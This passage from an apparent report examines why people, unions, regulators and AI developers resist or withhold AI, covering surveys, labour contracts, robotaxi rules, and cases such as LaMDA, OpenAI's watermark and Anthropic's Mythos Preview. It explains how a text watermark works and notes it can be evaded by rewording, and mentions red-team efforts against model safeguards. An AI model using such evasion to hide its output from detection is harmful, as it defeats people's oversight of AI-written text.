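The people who produce such work often accept AI for part of a job but not the rest. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they used AI for, and why. One academic used it to get the key points for a lecture but wouldn't let it write the lecture, because "That wouldn’t be my contribution". A marketer was happy to use AI to extend an existing promotional image but thought that generating a whole poster would take away the integrity of art. Surveys about whole occupations miss these distinctions and would probably overstate the objections of people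 like these two.

### Whether people act on their objections

People sometimes say they would use a product they don't think anyone should build. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 100 people about AI in five professions. Their averages imply that 38 wanted an AI elementary school teacher to be developed, while 43 would use one, so at least five would use one they thought shouldn't be developed. For AI telemarketers, more people supported development (63) than would use them (46). Presumably some supported AI telemarketing but didn't want to receive the calls themselves.

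Many people already use chatbots for emotional support, although Friis and Riley's participants put therapists among the jobs most firmly off limits to AI. In a 2025 survey by Ryan McBain and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used AI chatbots for mental health advice, and 93% of those users found it helpful. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT classed 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, or roughly 340 million of the approximately 18 billion messages users sent each week.

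These users may not be contradicting themselves. Many are younger than the adults whom Friis and Riley surveyed, and a person can oppose replacing therapists but still use a chatbot when no therapist is available, as a teenager who can't sleep at 2 a.m. might. Surveys about replacing an occupation are a poor guide to what people will do when no human help is available.

Some people act on their objections to AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* describes a follow-up in which researchers invited earlier participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI would benefit them. Use of AI was 42% lower for each standard deviation increase in participants' earlier moral opposition. This is much better evidence of refusal than an opinion poll because participants who avoided AI gave up a benefit.

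People who object to AI on moral grounds seem to be a minority. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said their views would stay the same even if it proved beneficial. The later version adds that people with moral objections typically gave practical reasons for them. A worker who tells her manager that AI is inaccurate may therefore still refuse to use it after it becomes more accurate.

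Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of preference. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) found that workers follow AI recommendations less when an evaluator can see them do it, so some people who avoid AI in public may be willing to use it in private.

### Klarna and the return of human staff

Companies that bring people back after trying AI seem to be the clearest evidence that customers want humans. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. Its AI assistant, launched in early 2024, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of its customer service chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna also stopped hiring for more than a year.

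In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began testing a scheme that let employees log in and work remotely when needed. Siemiatkowski also said it was critical to tell customers that there would "be always a human if you want" (PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*).

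A Klarna spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first", and Siemiatkowski still expected its staff to shrink from 3,000 to 2,500 by the end of the year, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*. Sacra reports that by early 2026 the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, while Klarna kept people for VIP service. In November 2026 the company gave a small group of users another AI assistant, which helps with shopping, bookings and returns (EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users* (2026)).

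Klarna mostly changed which customers deal with a person. Siemiatkowski's complaint about quality is performance-based, and to that extent the company was correcting a use of AI that worked badly rather than declining one that worked well. His promise of a human on request responds to what customers want, but it doesn't show whether they want one on principle or because the chatbot can't resolve their refund.

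In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing a voice bot to answer customers' calls. The union said that calls were increasing and staff were working overtime. The bank then reversed the cuts and admitted that it still needed the jobs.

Customers say they would rather deal with people. In a December 2023 Gartner survey, 64% wanted companies not to use AI in customer service. The number of chats Klarna's AI assistant handles doesn't show that customers have changed their minds, because Klarna decides whether they reach the assistant or a person first. A fairer test would let customers choose between an AI that answers now and a person who answers in ten minutes, and count how many choose each.

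### Which objections better systems would remove

Doubts about accuracy should fade as AI improves, though probably more slowly than the error rate falls, because people remember a machine's mistakes. Patients' worry that AI ignores what is unique about them should also fade if systems adapt to individuals and patients notice.

Familiarity with AI may make people more willing to accept its use. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans judged 100 ways of using or treating AI, and those with more experience of AI found them more acceptable. The correlation was modest (0.22), and it could arise partly because people who already like AI use it more.

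Eriksson and colleagues also asked people whether each use of AI was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. Perceived risk and benefit alone accounted for 70% of the variation in average acceptability, and adding the other three qualities raised this to 91%. A more accurate model would do little about those three. Disclosure could reduce some of the dishonesty, although the art experiments suggest that it would also make the work less attractive. Accountability mattered most when organisations used AI, and a law specifying who is responsible for a bad decision would improve it more than a better model would. Concern about accountability may be part of the objection to automated judges.

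Workers' fear of losing their jobs should grow as AI improves, even as complaints about its quality decline, at least until workers have some other assurance about their income.

Childcare is harder to predict. Parents may object because they believe a child needs a person who loves her, or because they doubt that a machine could be safer than a careful adult, even when a survey asks them to assume it is. Only the second objection would weaken if such a machine existed and had a long safety record.

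Objections to AI are most likely to last in activities that people value because humans do them. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. People still pay to watch humans play chess, and tournaments ban players from using chess programs during games.

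## Opposition from colleagues, unions, professions and voters

People who don't object to AI may still avoid it because of how others might react. A colleague may think they are lazy, a union may strike, or a city may ban the product. In the adoption rule, S represents these social consequences.

### What colleagues think of people who use AI

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, report four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and they were right. In a hiring task with money at stake, described in the team's 2024 poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, people who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users less often. The penalty disappeared when the evaluator was a frequent user, according to Fuqua School of Business' *Should You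 Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*

Colleagues can judge someone who uses AI as less competent even when the work is identical. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of code. Those who believed that AI had helped to write it rated its author's competence 9% lower, and the drop was larger for women and older workers. Clients can react the same way. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people read fictional advertisements for family doctors. They rated the doctors who mentioned using AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them.

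Some people will pay to punish AI users. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, had one group count emojis in a grid for a £1 bonus, with or without AI's help. A second group of 491 people could then spend their own money to destroy those bonuses, paying 1p for every 5p destroyed. On average they destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used AI on all five grids, compared with about 10% for someone who could have used it but didn't. Punishment was cheap, and counting emojis is an unusual task that takes almost nothing but effort, so people may be more forgiving of a colleague who uses AI to summarise a report.

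The best evidence that such attitudes change behaviour comes from Almog, who hired 450 freelancers to sort images with AI advice and offered the best performers better-paid work. When an evaluator could see how often workers switched to the AI's answer, they switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers knew that the evaluator had instructions to consider only their likely accuracy, so switching less hurt their chances of getting the better-paid work.

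Their fear was reasonable, though. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, and tied each rater's pay to the accuracy of the worker they were paired with. Raters still marked a worker down slightly more for following the AI three extra times than for getting one answer wrong.

Frequent AI users don't impose the penalty, so it should shrink as AI spreads. But an office where hardly anyone uses AI openly could stay that way for a long time, because each person is waiting for the others to start.

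AI can also make people feel judged when no colleague is watching. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,332 US workers imagined preparing a presentation. Some imagined asking an AI for help, and others imagined the AI offering it unprompted. Unrequested help made people doubt their own competence more, and those who felt more threatened were less willing to accept it. Whether the AI asked permission or simply produced a draft made no significant difference. The effects were small, and participants only imagined the pop-up message. Getting one every morning could be more annoying or easier to ignore.

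### The survey of workplace sabotage

In April 2026 WRITER, which sells AI agents to businesses, announced that 29% of employees it surveyed admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The figure was 44% among Gen Z, the youngest workers. The survey covered 1,200 employees and 1,200 senior executives in the United States and Europe.

WRITER defines sabotage very broadly, and its examples are refusing to use AI, using unapproved AI tools, and entering company information into public ones. The last two are ways of using AI, and employees who do them may be more enthusiastic about AI than their employers. WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 35% of employees in the same survey had put proprietary information into public AI tools, but 29% admitted to sabotage of any kind. At least 6% had therefore done something on WRITER's list without calling it sabotage.

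*Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports that some employees tampered with performance reviews or deliberately produced poor work to make AI look bad. These acts are sabotage by any definition, but WRITER's announcement doesn't give the number of people who committed them. Of those who admitted to sabotage, 30% gave fear for their jobs as a reason, which is about 9% of all employees surveyed. Almost as many cited security risks (28%) and a badly executed company strategy (26%).

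The survey also left out anyone who avoids AI completely, because only employees who used generative AI at work could take part. WRITER has a commercial interest in the result, since its article recommends its own product. The survey shows that some employees resist their companies' plans, but 29% is not a usable estimate of how many refuse AI.

In a June 2026 survey of 1,005 US workers, 13% admitted to pretending to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*). A manager who relies on what she sees could therefore overestimate AI use, as well as underestimate it when workers hide it.

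Workers may have good reason to resist. Lichtenberg also reports a study by the investment firm Apollo that found real wage growth slowed after 2023 by 6.7 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other occupations, though employment didn't change significantly. The study used Anthropic's data on Claude and could match only 321 of roughly 800 occupations. A wider review of research found little sign of falling wages across the economy.

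Even if Apollo is right, one worker's refusal to use AI won't raise wages in her occupation. She could also lose her job, since 60% of the executives in WRITER's survey planned to lay off people who can't or won't use AI. To protect her wages, she needs other workers to refuse with her, or someone with the power to make the company stop.

### Mokyr's decision rule

Economists usually assume that firms will adopt a new technology if it is profitable. Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, argues that the market is only one of the ways in which a society decides. Mokyr, an economic historian, combines three of them in one rule:

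G = αGM + βGD + (1−α−β)GV

GM is the market's decision, GD is the decision of an authorised body such as a parliament, court or panel of experts, and GV is the result of a popular vote. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights α and β are the shares of cases that the market and the authorised body decide, and voters decide the rest. G can be read as the chance that the technology is accepted.

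Suppose a town has 1,000 voters. Driverless taxis would save 400 of them $300 a year each in fares. The other 600 never take taxis and would each lose $100 a year from heavier traffic. The town would gain $120,000 a year and lose $60,000, for a net gain of $60,000. The taxis are profitable (GM = 1) and the council likes them (GD = 1), but voters would reject them in a referendum by 600 to 400 (GV = 0).

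| Who decides | α | β | Weight of the vote | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The market alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A mixture | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A referendum alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The taxis are the same in every row. They pass if the market decides and fail if the voters do.

As Mokyr points out, it is hard to vote no in a market, so the 600 are in the same position as the passers-by with the face-recognition glasses. People who expect to lose from a new technology therefore have a reason to move the decision out of the market, and much of the conflict is about who gets to decide.

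Mokyr gives the example of water fluoridation. In 1992 about 62% of Americans on public water supplies had fluoridated water, but only 16% did in California and 2% in Nevada, where he says voters had decided the matter by referendum. Those states differ from the rest of the country in other ways, so the votes may not explain the whole gap.

The winners could in principle pay the losers. If each taxi rider in the example gave up $225 of her savings, the town could pay every non-rider $150, and everybody would be better off. Mokyr says such direct payments are rare. It is hard to work out who lost and how much, people have an incentive to exaggerate their losses, and the winners have to organise themselves to pay.

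### Why resistance can be rational

Mokyr argues that people who resist a technology are often acting sensibly if they won't be compensated for their losses, even if society as a whole would gain. He contrasts the owners of machines with the owners of skills. When steam engines replaced water power in Britain, mill owners lost money on their old sites, but they could buy steam engines and share in the new profits. A 45-year-old weaver who had spent twenty years learning his trade couldn't sell his skill and buy another. His children might do well in the new economy, but that would do little to make up for his own loss.

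Mokyr notes that the mass unemployment people feared in nineteenth-century Britain didn't arrive. A weaver's fear was still rational, because new jobs for other people didn't restore his income.

A small group that loses from a technology can also block it, even when a much larger group would gain more in total. If driverless taxis cost 100 drivers $20,000 a year each and save 100,000 passengers $50 each, the drivers lose $2 million and the passengers gain $5 million. But the drivers will go to council meetings to object, while hardly any passengers will spend an evening at one to save $50.

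Resistance can also be a bargaining tactic. Mokyr says that workers who would benefit from a machine may still oppose it to get a larger share of the profit. Observers can't always tell whether a union wants a larger share or wants to keep the machine out for good, at least until the employer makes an offer.

### Automation at US ports

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts. Its contract with USMX, the employers' alliance, runs until 30 September 2030 and prohibits fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. The previous contract also restricted full automation, according to S&P Global (2023).

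Employers can introduce other technology, but they must first agree staffing levels with the union. If local talks do not produce an agreement within 120 days, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

The contract allows remote operation of the cranes that stack containers in the yard, but requires at least one operator per crane while the terminal is serving both ships and trucks. If software let one person supervise five cranes, a terminal with 20 cranes would need only four operators. The contract would still require 20, so the employer would have little reason to buy the software to save on wages.

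Autonomous trucks and cranes have replaced human operators at the Long Beach Container Terminal in California, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. But in 2018 the consulting firm McKinsey found that automated ports, though cheaper to operate, were less productive than conventional ones. Some East Coast terminals might therefore choose not to automate fully even if the union let them.

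Dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024, and their contract raises top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years. Fortune (2025) reported that nearly 99% of those who voted approved it. Under Mokyr's rule, the union and the arbitrator are closer to an authorised body, backed by the threat of a strike. The contract vote was not a popular vote in his sense, because importers and shoppers, who might have gained from cheaper shipping, could not take part.

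### AI in Hollywood contracts

Screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and actors for 118, partly over AI. The contracts that ended the strikes restrict AI much less than the port contract restricts automation. The writers' contract was due to expire on 1 May 2026 and the actors' on 30 June 2026, so later agreements may have changed the details.

The 2023 writers' contract let studios use AI but removed much of the saving. Studios normally pay less for rewriting a script than for writing one from scratch. A studio could therefore have used AI to generate a bad first draft for almost nothing, then paid a writer the lower rate to fix it. Under the contract, an AI draft didn't count as an earlier writer's work, so it couldn't reduce the writer's pay or credit. Studios also couldn't require writers to use AI, but writers could use it if the studio agreed.

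The actors' contract required studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica of her, and in most cases to pay her for its use. If a studio wanted to use a wholly synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise have played, it had to notify the union and bargain over the use.

These terms mostly leave the decision to use AI with the studio, but they reduce the money it would save. They apply only to companies that sign the agreements. A producer that hasn't signed can make a film with no human actors, and if audiences like it, the unions will find it harder to hold their position with the studios that did sign.

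### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis clearly attract customers in the places that allow them. Waymo, which Google's parent company owns, gave more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Earlier surveys suggested much less demand. Brookings' *Putting on the brakes*, a commentary from the late 2010s, reported that over 70% of US drivers would be too afraid to ride in an autonomous vehicle, and that people had attacked Waymo's cars in Phoenix.

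In other places, politicians decide whether to allow driverless cars. New York State has long required a human driver at the wheel, even during tests. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers and transport unions had opposed it. In Boston, where the Teamsters union has campaigned against Waymo, city councillors proposed in 2025 requiring a human safety operator in every driverless car.

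In California, whether autonomous vehicles could be deployed has depended heavily on which public body had the authority to decide. In August 2023, San Francisco officials objected to more driverless taxis, partly because the cars had got in the way of fire engines. But the decision belonged to a state commission, which approved the expansion by three votes to one. The state legislature also passed bills, supported by the Teamsters, that required a human driver in heavy autonomous trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

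Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. A city that keeps Waymo out to protect passengers and pedestrians is therefore probably accepting more injuries.

But the cars also make mistakes that don't appear in the injury figures. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety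 Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The injury figures don't settle whether the freeway ban was right, because most of the miles they cover were on slower roads. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. A car that enters a closed lane at 65 miles an hour could kill a road worker, and the state can act before that happens. The freeway service failed at something an ordinary driver manages, so the ban doesn't count as refusing a usable capability under the four-part test.

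### Protecting people or protecting incomes

Defenders of these restrictions say that they protect workers from harm, or that a product's opponents notice faults that the company selling it would rather ignore. Both can be true. In October 2023, two months after the state overruled San Francisco's objections, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars.

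A group can also be right about a product's faults while protecting its own income. In January 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan to have AI advise a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder said that state bar associations, which regulate lawyers, had threatened him with prosecution. Lawyers have an interest in keeping such products out of court. But in 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing.

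Motives are hard to observe, so it is more useful to look at how opponents respond when the facts change.

| Evidence | If the objection is to a fault | If it protects incomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer fixes the fault | Opposition fades | Opposition continues |
| The employer guarantees jobs and pay | Opposition continues | Opposition fades |
| Who objects | Also people with no income at stake | Mainly people whose work is at risk |
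| What the restriction covers | The dangerous use | Any use that replaces workers |

The port contract seems mostly to protect incomes. The union accepted some automation in return for guaranteed jobs, and the contract requires one operator per crane however safe the crane is. This can still be legitimate, because dockworkers would bear a real loss from automation and the contract compensates them in a way the market probably wouldn't. The objection is that other people pay for it, and may pay more than the dockworkers gain.

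California's freeway ban looks much more like a response to a fault. It followed specific failures and did not restrict the city service, even though that service competes with far more taxi drivers. The Hollywood terms are harder to classify because an actor who refuses to be copied may be protecting her fees, or may not want a studio to make her say things she never said. Higher pay would address only the first concern.

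Comparing places with and without automation would be the best way to test the safety objection. Researchers could compare injuries per million containers at Long Beach with those at similar ports that still use human operators, or injury crashes in cities that admitted Waymo with those in similar cities that kept it out. If the places with automation were safer and opponents still cited safety, their argument would look much weaker. A restriction can also state in advance what would end it. For example, California could let Waymo back onto freeways once its cars reliably recognise a closed lane. A law that always requires a human driver gives the company no such standard to meet.

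## Systems that developers built and did not release

When a company builds a system and decides not to release it, nobody outside the company can use it, and outsiders may not know it exists. By contrast, residents of a city that bans driverless taxis can still see them working elsewhere.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals could buy a diagnostic system and each has a 90% chance of declining. About 100 would still use it, and the rest could learn from them. If the developer declines to sell it, no hospital uses it, and the developer gives up the profit from a release, minus whatever profit its other products would lose.

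Outsiders struggle to check whether an unreleased system works because they usually have only the developer's word, and a company may want people to think it has something too powerful to sell. As with face recognition, one developer's refusal keeps a capability out of use only until someone else builds and releases it.

### Google's LaMDA chatbot

Google had a fluent chatbot years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, engineer Daniel De Freitas started it as a side project, and it became public in a 2020 research paper. His team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, but Google's leaders refused because it didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the type of model behind modern chatbots, joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA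 (Language Model for Dialogue Applications).

The two men also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Google ran experiments but didn't offer a public demo, and both men left in late 2021 to start a chatbot company. Google considered releasing a version in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, said it decided not to after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company.

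Employees said Google executives also feared that a bad demo could damage search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Soon after ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers than a small startup did, CNBC reported.

Google became less cautious after ChatGPT's release. In December 2022 its leaders declared a "code red", according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). They believed the public would forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. Jen Gennai, the head of AI governance, suggested that a score of 80 or 85% on fairness might be enough for a launch. On 6 February 2023 Google's chief executive announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA (Pichai, *An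 important next step on our AI journey*, 2023). One employee who tested Bard found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Members of Gennai's team judged Bard unready, and people familiar with the matter said she overruled them. Gennai said a group of senior leaders had made the decision and added safeguards. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release.

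LaMDA may not have been good enough to count as a usable capability. A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day. His objection was about LaMDA's performance, and the test results support it. Google says LaMDA had improved, but the company had also lowered the standard.

### OpenAI's text watermark

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets someone with a secret key recognise a model's writing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed one while working at OpenAI. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, p, and normally picks among them at random. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the last few words produce a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the model picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p). To anyone without the key, the numbers look random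 and each word still appears with probability p, so the writing reads the same as it would without the watermark. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r, and someone with the key can detect this.

Suppose the model repeatedly chooses between two equally likely words. In ordinary text, the r values of the chosen words would average 0.5. With the watermark, the model always chooses the word with the higher r value, so the average rises to about 0.67. Over 200 choices, chance typically moves the average by only 0.02, so the watermark is obvious. Over 10 choices, chance typically moves it by 0.09, so a short answer is hard to identify.

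The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. OpenAI said that people could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and that the watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. The newspaper also reported that people around the world favoured an AI detection tool by four to one in one OpenAI survey, while nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said in another that they would use it less if OpenAI added a watermark and a rival didn't.

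Those who would gain most from the watermark, such as teachers, often don't choose the chatbot. But the users' answers are weak evidence of how much business OpenAI would lose. If 30% of users cut their use by 10%, total use would fall by about 3%.

In October 2024 Google published details of a text watermark it was already using in its Gemini chatbot. In a test on nearly 20 million responses, users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally, which shows that they didn't notice a drop in quality. But a student might still switch to a chatbot without a watermark to avoid being caught. OpenAI would therefore have less reason to worry about losing users if every major rival also added a watermark, which a law could require them all to do.

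### OpenAI's voice cloning

In late 2022 OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. In March 2024 the company announced that it was giving the tool only to a small group of partners because of the risk of impersonation, especially in an election year. The partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. One partner, a hospital group, used a recording from a school project to recreate the voice of a young patient whose brain tumour had affected her speech.

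OpenAI gave up little by restricting the tool, because it already used the same technology to sell preset voices. It also avoided some legal trouble, though it didn't give that as a reason. OpenAI withdrew a preset ChatGPT voice in May 2024 after lawyers for the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like hers. The company maintained that the voice belonged to someone else.

In March 2025, a year after announcing its voice-cloning tool, OpenAI still had it in limited testing, even though competitors were selling similar products. ElevenLabs had offered voice cloning since January 2023, and a year later security researchers linked its software to a robocall that imitated President Biden and told people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful barrier to copying someone's voice without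 consent. Scammers could therefore easily clone a voice without OpenAI's tool.

### Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The public learned of the model a month later, because Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in an open data store, according to Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026).

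On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview generally. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The *System Card* (2026) gives these skills as the main reason for the decision and notes that Anthropic's safety policy did not require it. Anthropic instead offered the model to partners such as Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It committed up to $100 million in free use (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*).

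Cost may have been another reason. According to The Decoder, the leaked draft described the model as "very expensive for us to serve", and Anthropic wanted to make it more efficient before a general release. Partners who had used up their credits paid five times the price of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model in June. To the extent that Anthropic was waiting for the model to get cheaper, it had not refused to release it.

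A small group in a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement despite the restriction, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). In May, Schneier's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the two models comparable, and that OpenAI's was generally available. Anthropic may still have had a lead, because a newer version of Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattack exercises (AISI).

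On 9 June, 63 days after announcing the restriction, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Separate AI systems check users' requests and send those about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way round these safeguards, although the UK institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic gave a less restricted version, Mythos 5, only to vetted partners.

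Anthropic said it released Fable 5 because it had become more confident in the safeguards. The launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). The new model cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had a competing product. Because these changes coincided, outsiders can't tell which mattered most to the decision.

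Anthropic refused to sell such a model to the public for about two months, and it has restricted the most dangerous hacking capabilities for longer. OpenAI, its main rival, adopted a similar policy, which makes the restrictions easier for both companies to keep. In September it planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

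### Withholding a result and stopping the work

A developer can also withhold what its AI discovers. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that Mythos Preview had helped find, one on a proposed digital signature system and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

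In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat and that newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

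The statement announced no pause in the research. Both companies defended testing their models' cryptographic skills, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause this work and that it was unclear whether all of them did.

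Keeping a result secret stops most people from using it, but the laboratory still has it and can build on it, and a spy might steal it. Stopping the work would prevent that laboratory from finding more weaknesses, but would do nothing about those it had already found, and another laboratory could continue it.

Secrecy also fails if someone else makes the same discovery. If each other capable group has a 20% chance of finding a weakness within a year, the secret has an 80% chance of lasting the year with one such group, but only a 33% chance with five working independently. The companies don't need the secret to last forever, because they plan to move their own systems to the newer encryption by the middle of 2027, and after that an attack on the old kind would do them much less damage. Other organisations may take longer, and changing the encryption can't protect messages that someone has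 already intercepted and stored.

### What happens when a rival releases the same thing

Developers usually say they withheld these systems because releasing them could harm other people. Their commercial motives often become public through leaks or former employees.

| What the developer withheld | Stated reason | Other possible motive | How long the refusal held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaMDA | Safety and fairness | Reputation and search revenue | About three years |
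| Text watermark | Easy to evade, unfair to some writers | Loss of customers | At least a year after it was ready |
| Voice cloning | Impersonation | Legal exposure | At least two years after OpenAI built it |
| Mythos Preview | Hacking | Cost of running it | 63 days for a public version, longer for the hacking skills |
| Cryptographic findings | Attacks on encryption | Safety of the companies' own systems | Months so far |

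A rival's launch can lead a developer to release a system it had held back. Suppose releasing the system would earn $50 million but cost $60 million in expected lawsuits and scandals. The developer would lose $10 million by releasing it, so it holds the system back. If a rival then launches the same thing and holding back would lose the developer $30 million as existing customers leave, releasing becomes the better choice by $20 million. If the developer would lose only $5 million of business, it still does better by holding back.

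Google was in the first position, because chatbots threatened its main business. OpenAI seems to have been in the second with voice cloning. With the watermark, by contrast, OpenAI risks losing customers by releasing it, and each rival that adopts one reduces that risk. So competition quickly ended Google's refusal, which put its largest source of income at risk, but it doesn't end every refusal.

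A rival's release also weakens the ethical case for holding back a capability, because people who want to misuse it can use the rival's product. Some of the case remains, because voice cloning inside ChatGPT would reach far more people than a specialist product, including many who would never have looked for one.

Five cases are too few to give a success rate, and they are not a random sample. They come from two famous American laboratories and Google, which attract leaks and reporters. Discussions between the government and the laboratories about the cryptography findings stayed secret for months. A company that quietly shelves a working system without a leak won't appear in the table, so the cases probably understate how long refusals can last. They may also overstate how often developers hold back out of concern for others, since companies have reason to publicise that motive.

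Even when outsiders notice that a model is missing, they may be wrong about who withheld it. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, mostly out of public view. In June 2026 it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about three weeks, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). A customer who couldn't get GPT-5.6 might have assumed that OpenAI was limiting access on its own initiative.

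## Earlier technologies that were feasible and refused

AI developers' refusals are too recent to show how long a refusal can last, or how much people will give up to keep a technology out of use. Older technologies have a longer record. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has been collecting cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others.

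The researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. All three are examples of restraint, which means deciding to delay, limit or abandon a technology despite having reason to pursue it. Restraint is broader than refusing a feasible technology, because it also includes holding back from technologies that nobody has yet made work.

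### Geoengineering

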